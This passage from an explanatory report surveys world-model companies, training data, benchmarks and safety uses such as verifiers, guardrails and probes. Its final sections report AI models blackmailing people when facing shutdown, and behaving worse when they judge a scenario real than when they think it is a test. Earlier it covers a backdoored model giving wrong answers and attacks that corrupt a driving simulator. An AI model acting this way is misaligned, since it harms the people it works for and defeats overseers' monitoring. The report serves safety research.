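The scores do not confirm Sutskever's claim about next-word prediction either. OpenAI also trains its models to reason in private messages before they act, so Astra's success does not show how much of its ability comes from predicting text.

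### AMI Labs and World Labs

AMI Labs announced a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, with backers including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) presents the company as LeCun's bet against the rest of the industry. LeCun told an audience at Brown that companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". AMI Labs does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Gamble writes favourably about its prospects but discloses that the company is in the investor Zetta's portfolio.

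AMI Labs' choice of customers fits LeCun's definition. Gamble lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as the company's main areas. An engineer who runs a chemical plant, for example, wants to know what will happen if she opens a valve, and has thousands of sensor readings but very little text to help a model predict it. The company's first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors.

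World Labs started from 3D scenes and has moved towards robots. Its main deals are these:

- **Before 2026:** It raised about $230 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026).
- **18 February 2026:** It announced a $1 billion round. Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026) reports that $200 million came from Autodesk, which makes design software, and that the chip companies AMD and Nvidia also took part.
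- **21 July:** It bought SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, for an undisclosed price.
- **28 September:** AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares.
- **13 November:** The sale to AMD closed.

World Labs bought SceniX seven weeks after Fei-Fei Li wrote in an essay that simulators are the most important kind of world model, a standard that Marble only partly met. When it announced the purchase, World Labs (2026) wrote that a robot has to understand how objects move and interact, and has to anticipate the consequences of its actions. That is close to LeCun's definition, although his company and World Labs have chosen very different designs.

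World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) also gives a practical reason. Each new task can require a lot of manual work and repeated tests on real robots, where failures are slow to identify and expensive to recover from. SceniX had been building systems to move this work into simulation.

AMD's reasons for buying World Labs have less to do with how "world model" is defined. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that building computing platforms requires "a deep understanding of how models are evolving". World Labs had already used AMD's processors to train and run its models. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) presents the deal as part of AMD's competition with Nvidia. The price is therefore poor evidence that investors have accepted World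 Labs' view of what a world model is.

Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that Li is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to Su. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) cites a calculation that the shares AMD issued were worth about $8 billion at closing, slightly less than the announced price.

### Google DeepMind and Nvidia

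World model research at Google DeepMind and Nvidia is part of a much larger business, so it has no funding round to compare with the start-ups'. DeepMind hopes to train agents in worlds generated by its Genie models. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes a test in which DeepMind put SIMA 2, an agent that had learned from commercial games, in unfamiliar worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent could find its way around, follow instructions and complete tasks. If training in generated worlds works on a large scale, developers will no longer have to build each training environment by hand.

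Nvidia's Cosmos is a family of open models that other developers can adapt for robots and vehicles. In a passage reproduced by oook.info, Nvidia defines world models as "generative AI models that understand the dynamics of the real world". Taken literally, this definition would exclude a JEPA, which does not generate images or video. Yet Nvidia invested in both AMI Labs and World Labs. Nvidia sells processors to all sides and can profit whichever approach succeeds, so its investments are weak evidence of which definition it thinks is right.

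The approaches also compete for the same customers. Tran notes that developers use both Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 for robotics. She suggests that generative models could supply the environments in which robots train, while non-generative models handle the robots' perception and planning. If so, some of the money now backing rival definitions may end up funding parts of the same system.

### Different definitions need different data

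In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing and colleagues put the choice of training data first among five design decisions. What counts as good data depends on what the model has to predict.

Training a video generator takes a lot of video, which the internet can supply. According to Tran, the self-driving company Wayve found that more data and computation predictably improved its generative world model. This makes such models attractive to investors, who can expect a larger budget to produce a better model.

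A system that builds 3D scenes needs information about geometry, such as photographs with known camera positions, depth measurements or existing 3D models. For this purpose, a set of still photographs may be more useful than a long film with no camera data, which is better suited to training a video generator.

A model for controlling robots needs records of what robots did and what happened next. Gamble explains that the best recordings come from people operating robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours its operators can work. Companies have tried several ways round this:

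- Meta trained V-JEPA 2 mostly on online video and added only a small set of robot recordings.
- 1X, which makes humanoid robots, starts with online video and continues with footage filmed from a person's point of view. A second model then turns its predictions into robot movements.
- Generalist uses about 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wear while doing everyday tasks.

Tran cites early results in which JEPA models matched generative ones using one-sixth to two-thirds as much training data, but adds that nobody yet knows whether this advantage will last at larger scale. Needing less data matters most in factories and hospitals, where suitable data can be expensive to collect.

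Researchers who look for internal world models usually start with a network that someone else has trained, often on text. They then need a correct description of the world to compare with the network's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, needed the true coordinates of every place they tested. Such descriptions are easy to get for a board game but hard for a conversation about someone's motives.

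### Progress on one measure may not be progress on another

Each group also has its own tests, so a better score leaves different things open:

| What researchers want | Main data | Usual measure | What a better score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing generated video | Online video, sometimes with actions | Visual quality or human preference | Whether objects respond correctly to actions |
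| An accurate 3D scene | Images, camera positions, depth and 3D models | Error in the positions of surfaces | How objects move when something touches them |
| A useful model for an agent | Recorded actions and their results | Success or reward on a task | Whether the model is accurate outside that task |
| A representation inside a network | Text or other sequences, plus known states | Probe accuracy | Whether the network uses the representation |

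Suppose a model of the corridor treats cells 2, 3 and 4 as the same place. Every picture it generates looks like a real view, so the model gets a perfect score for realism. An agent that uses the model to reach cell 5 can succeed every time by moving right, so the model also gets a perfect score on that task. But a probe that predicts the agent's cell from the model's internal state can be right at most 60% of the time if it is tested equally often in each cell, because it has to guess whenever the agent is in cell 2, 3 or 4.

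Chu and colleagues warn that papers can report strong progress under one interpretation of "world model" and still not be comparable with papers that use another. In tests by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos but scored only about a third as high as the best model on physical accuracy. An engineer who wanted a simulator would therefore have had good reason to pick another model, even though a film-maker choosing by realism would have picked Sora.

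The measures can also improve together. Tran cites research in which higher visual quality directly improved an agent's performance, as one would expect when the agent has to notice small details on the screen.

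## What does each meaning offer AI safety research?

If people build an explicit model of the environment, a program can use it to check an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. Developers can also test agents in generated environments without risking real damage. If a network already contains an internal world model, researchers can try to read it and compare it with what the network writes.

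### Checking actions against an explicit model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

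Suppose cell 5 of the corridor contains an open stairwell, and a robot is planning to move from cell 3 to cell 4. The world model predicts a 1% chance of sliding one cell too far for a fast move, and a 0.1% chance for a slow one. If the specification allows at most a 0.5% chance of entering cell 5, the verifier rejects the fast move and accepts the slow one.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

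"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. Dreamer and Genie are black-box simulators trained on data, which puts them only at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires proof that the model is consistent with the laws of physics. A more realistic video generator would therefore not rank higher unless people could also inspect how it works.

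The world model can be small for some tasks. To check an AI system that translates code between programming languages, the model needs to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Checking a household robot requires a model of homes and the people in them, which is much harder to write.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect and weights each theory, T, by how well it fits the data, D, and how short it is:

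P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

Among theories that fit equally well, each extra bit halves a theory's weight. A second component, the inference machine, uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

In the stairwell example, the data might give a 90% probability to a theory that the floor is dry and a 10% probability to a theory that it is wet. The chance of sliding is 0.1% if the floor is dry and 20% if it is wet, so the combined risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. A checker that relied only on the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and approve the move.

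Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system is not an agent because it has no lasting goals and can only output probabilities. They want to use it as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so this plan works only if non-agentic systems keep up with agents.

They also acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, but say laws and international agreements are also necessary.

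LeCun's 2022 design puts the check inside the agent, which uses its world model to search for actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost. The designers fix part of this cost in advance, and training cannot change that part. They can use it for safety constraints, such as a large penalty for any predicted state in which the robot is in cell 5. LeCun argues that this is safer than training a language model to avoid harmful answers, which makes them less likely but does not rule them out.

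But the planner and the safety check then share one world model. If the model wrongly predicts that the floor is dry, the planner will choose the fast move and the penalty will not apply. A separate checker could at least make different mistakes.

### What the programmes have produced

None of these three programmes seems to have shown a general-purpose agent operating safely under such a check by late 2026.

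Dalrymple and colleagues' position paper cites existing hand-written models for narrower systems, such as aircraft controllers, but some of its examples are still only proposals. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed world models with formal guarantees as a research area and noted that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". In July 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still described turning a learned model's dynamics into verifiable predictions as an open engineering problem.

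Bengio and colleagues' paper is a research plan and does not report results from a working Scientist AI. In the short term, they intend to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate risks. They expect the full version, which would require training a new system from scratch, to provide much stronger guarantees.

LeCun's programme has produced the most working components, but neither V-JEPA 2 nor LeWorldModel includes a safety penalty in its search for actions, so the experiments tested the planner but not the guardrails.

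### A guarantee is only as good as the model

A proof that a plan is safe applies to the modelled world, which may differ from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this guarantees at least 90% safety over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99.9% safety over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in a million per step. The real risk may be much lower, since many errors are harmless, but that cannot be assumed in the proof.

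Someone must also estimate ε, usually by testing the model against reality, so the guarantee still depends partly on tests. A low average error rate is not enough either. An agent that searches through many plans may choose one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it, as the policy in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment did.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose that the model list the things a person might do, without predicting which one will happen. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every action on the list.

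Suppose a robot in cell 2 is carrying a hot pan, and a person is standing in cell 5. If the list of what the person may do includes only staying still and walking one cell left, the robot can safely move to cell 3. If the list also includes running two cells left, the verifier must reject the move because the two could collide. Adding actions to the list makes it less likely to leave out what the person actually does, but may prevent the robot from doing anything useful.

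Dalrymple and colleagues reject the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to pose a serious danger, and that if it can do so, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can check. Richens and colleagues' method of extracting transition probabilities from an agent's choices might help, but only if the agent cooperates with the test.

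Their better reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. In an explicit model, those assumptions are at least written down, so people can find and correct the bad ones.

### Reading what a network represents

The other strategy starts with the network's own representations. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether a language model can represent a text correctly while giving false answers about it.

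Their texts described two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their method turns its activations into a list of facts:

1. Linear probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations at each token.
2. A measure of similarity estimates which of them belong together. It uses 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in the activations, where "Greg" and "nurse" should be similar if Greg is the nurse.
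3. A program attaches each country, occupation and food to the most similar name, producing propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

In a separate test, the researchers swapped the contents of these 50 dimensions between two people. The model then assigned each person's country to the other, so it was using this information.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. In one test, they made the model answer falsely by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they fine-tuned a backdoor into the model that made it give wrong answers in certain circumstances.

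Each score below is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions across the true and extracted lists. For example, a method that recognised every attribute but assigned them all to Greg would get three of its six propositions right. The two lists would contain nine distinct propositions, so the score would be 3/9, or 0.33.

| Text and condition | Model's answers | Probes |
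|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, "answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, "answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, "answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish translations, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction and the backdoor greatly changed the answers but had much less effect on what the probes found. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent their input faithfully even when they respond unfaithfully. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm whenever the answer contradicts what the probes found.

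The probes are not yet accurate enough to use in a monitor. On ordinary short stories, the model got all six facts right 93% of the time, but the probes only 55%. A monitor that flagged every disagreement between the probes and the model would therefore raise a false alarm on at least 38% of the stories.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the text stated every fact that the probes had to find. The model answered the opposite because it was instructed to, so these results don't show that probes could detect a plan that a model hides on its own initiative. Such a plan might involve facts that appear nowhere in the text.

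### What a probe can miss

A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Feng and colleagues partly overcome this limit by combining simple concepts. With 40 names and 40 countries, for example, 80 learned directions can represent 1,600 possible facts about where people live. But if Greg steals a password in the text, probes for countries, occupations and foods will not detect it.

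Some researchers instead look for a general direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They have found directions that work across several datasets and used them to make a model treat false statements as true. A probe based on such a direction could check a statement on an unfamiliar subject, but someone would still have to think of the statement.

A representation may also be limited to one kind of text. The results on stories and in Spanish partly address this concern, since the probes had trained on neither. But all the texts contained the same kinds of facts, and the similarity measure already had trouble separating the second and third people when a text described three.

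Facts that change are even harder to read from a model's activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to study how models track objects in boxes, and found that Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently encode the overall state in its activations at the final token. A monitor that read only those activations could miss the current state even if the model could work it out from information stored at earlier tokens.

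The same experiments illustrate how a monitor's accuracy can be misleading. Each text had seven boxes with up to three objects in each, so most objects were absent from any given box. A probe that always answered "not present" could score well without detecting anything. Dangerous facts are also rare, so a safety monitor that never detected them could look accurate too.

### Why an accurate model can be hard to read

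A world model such as MuZero's can be good for planning but leave out facts that a safety reviewer cares about. For example, the model used by a robot in a corridor might treat "door closed" and "door closed, person behind it" as the same state because the person never affected the reward during training. The robot could then push the door into someone, even if it had performed well until then.

This is a particular problem for LeCun's guardrails. A penalty for turning the gripper too far requires reading its angle from the predicted state, but LeWorldModel's vectors did not fully preserve that angle. Tran argues that JEPA-style systems are inherently opaque because they discard information during training and have no built-in way to inspect what remains. Researchers can add decoders and probes, as Maes and colleagues did, but these cannot recover discarded information.

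A readable model may be of little use for predicting behaviour. In most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, the board that the probes read had no causal role. An alarm based on such a representation could fail to go off while the network did something dangerous for other reasons.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, an agent's success on tasks is evidence that its predictions are useful, but not that a reviewer can find the relevant dangers in them. Probe accuracy shows that some facts can be read from the agent's internal representations, but the developer also needs interventions to show that the agent's decisions depend on those facts. If a separate checker can block every dangerous action, the agent need not be readable, but the checker's model has to be accurate.

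*A Definition and Roadmap* argues that making parts of a learned model legible, such as its estimate of speed, is not enough. It recommends that developers combine these models with formal verification and control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines stable. It also recommends stopping the machine whenever its predictions involve unfamiliar situations, and showing operators how uncertain the predictions are, because people tend to trust a realistic simulation too much.

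### Testing agents in generated environments

A test in a generated environment is useful only if the agent would behave in a similar way outside.

The Gemini Robotics Team successfully ranked robot policies with a video model, which is the best evidence that such tests can work. But safety also depends on how often a policy fails, and even the top-ranked policy may fail often enough to be dangerous.

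Tran cites a study in which driving and robotics world models generated cars that swerved for no physical reason, collisions with no visible effect and objects that passed through barriers. No model averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria. Errors like these can make a dangerous policy look safe, because a test may not record a crash if the simulated car can pass through a barrier unharmed.

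An attacker could also tamper with the test. In a February 2026 experiment that Tran describes, researchers altered the spatial data that a driving world model receives, causing it to add or remove vehicles in the videos it generated. Their targeted attacks succeeded up to 55% of the time, and the videos still looked normal. Training on the corrupted videos made a driving system's planning about 20% worse.

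Even with a perfect simulator, ruling out rare failures would take a very large number of runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without needing intervention, it probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. They also note that the result may no longer apply if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

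Another problem is that language-model agents may recognise that they are in a test. Tran reports that Anthropic put 16 models in simulated workplaces where they faced being shut down. Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it believed the scenario was a test.

This result is a reason not to rely on good behaviour in a simulation, but it does not measure behaviour in deployment. All the scenarios were artificial, including those that Claude took to be real. The researchers also compared cases by whether Claude concluded the scenario was real, so other differences between those cases may explain part of the difference in behaviour.

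Tran expects this problem to grow as agents acquire better world models, because an agent that predicts the real world accurately may notice where a simulation differs from it. More realistic environments would make those differences harder to find.
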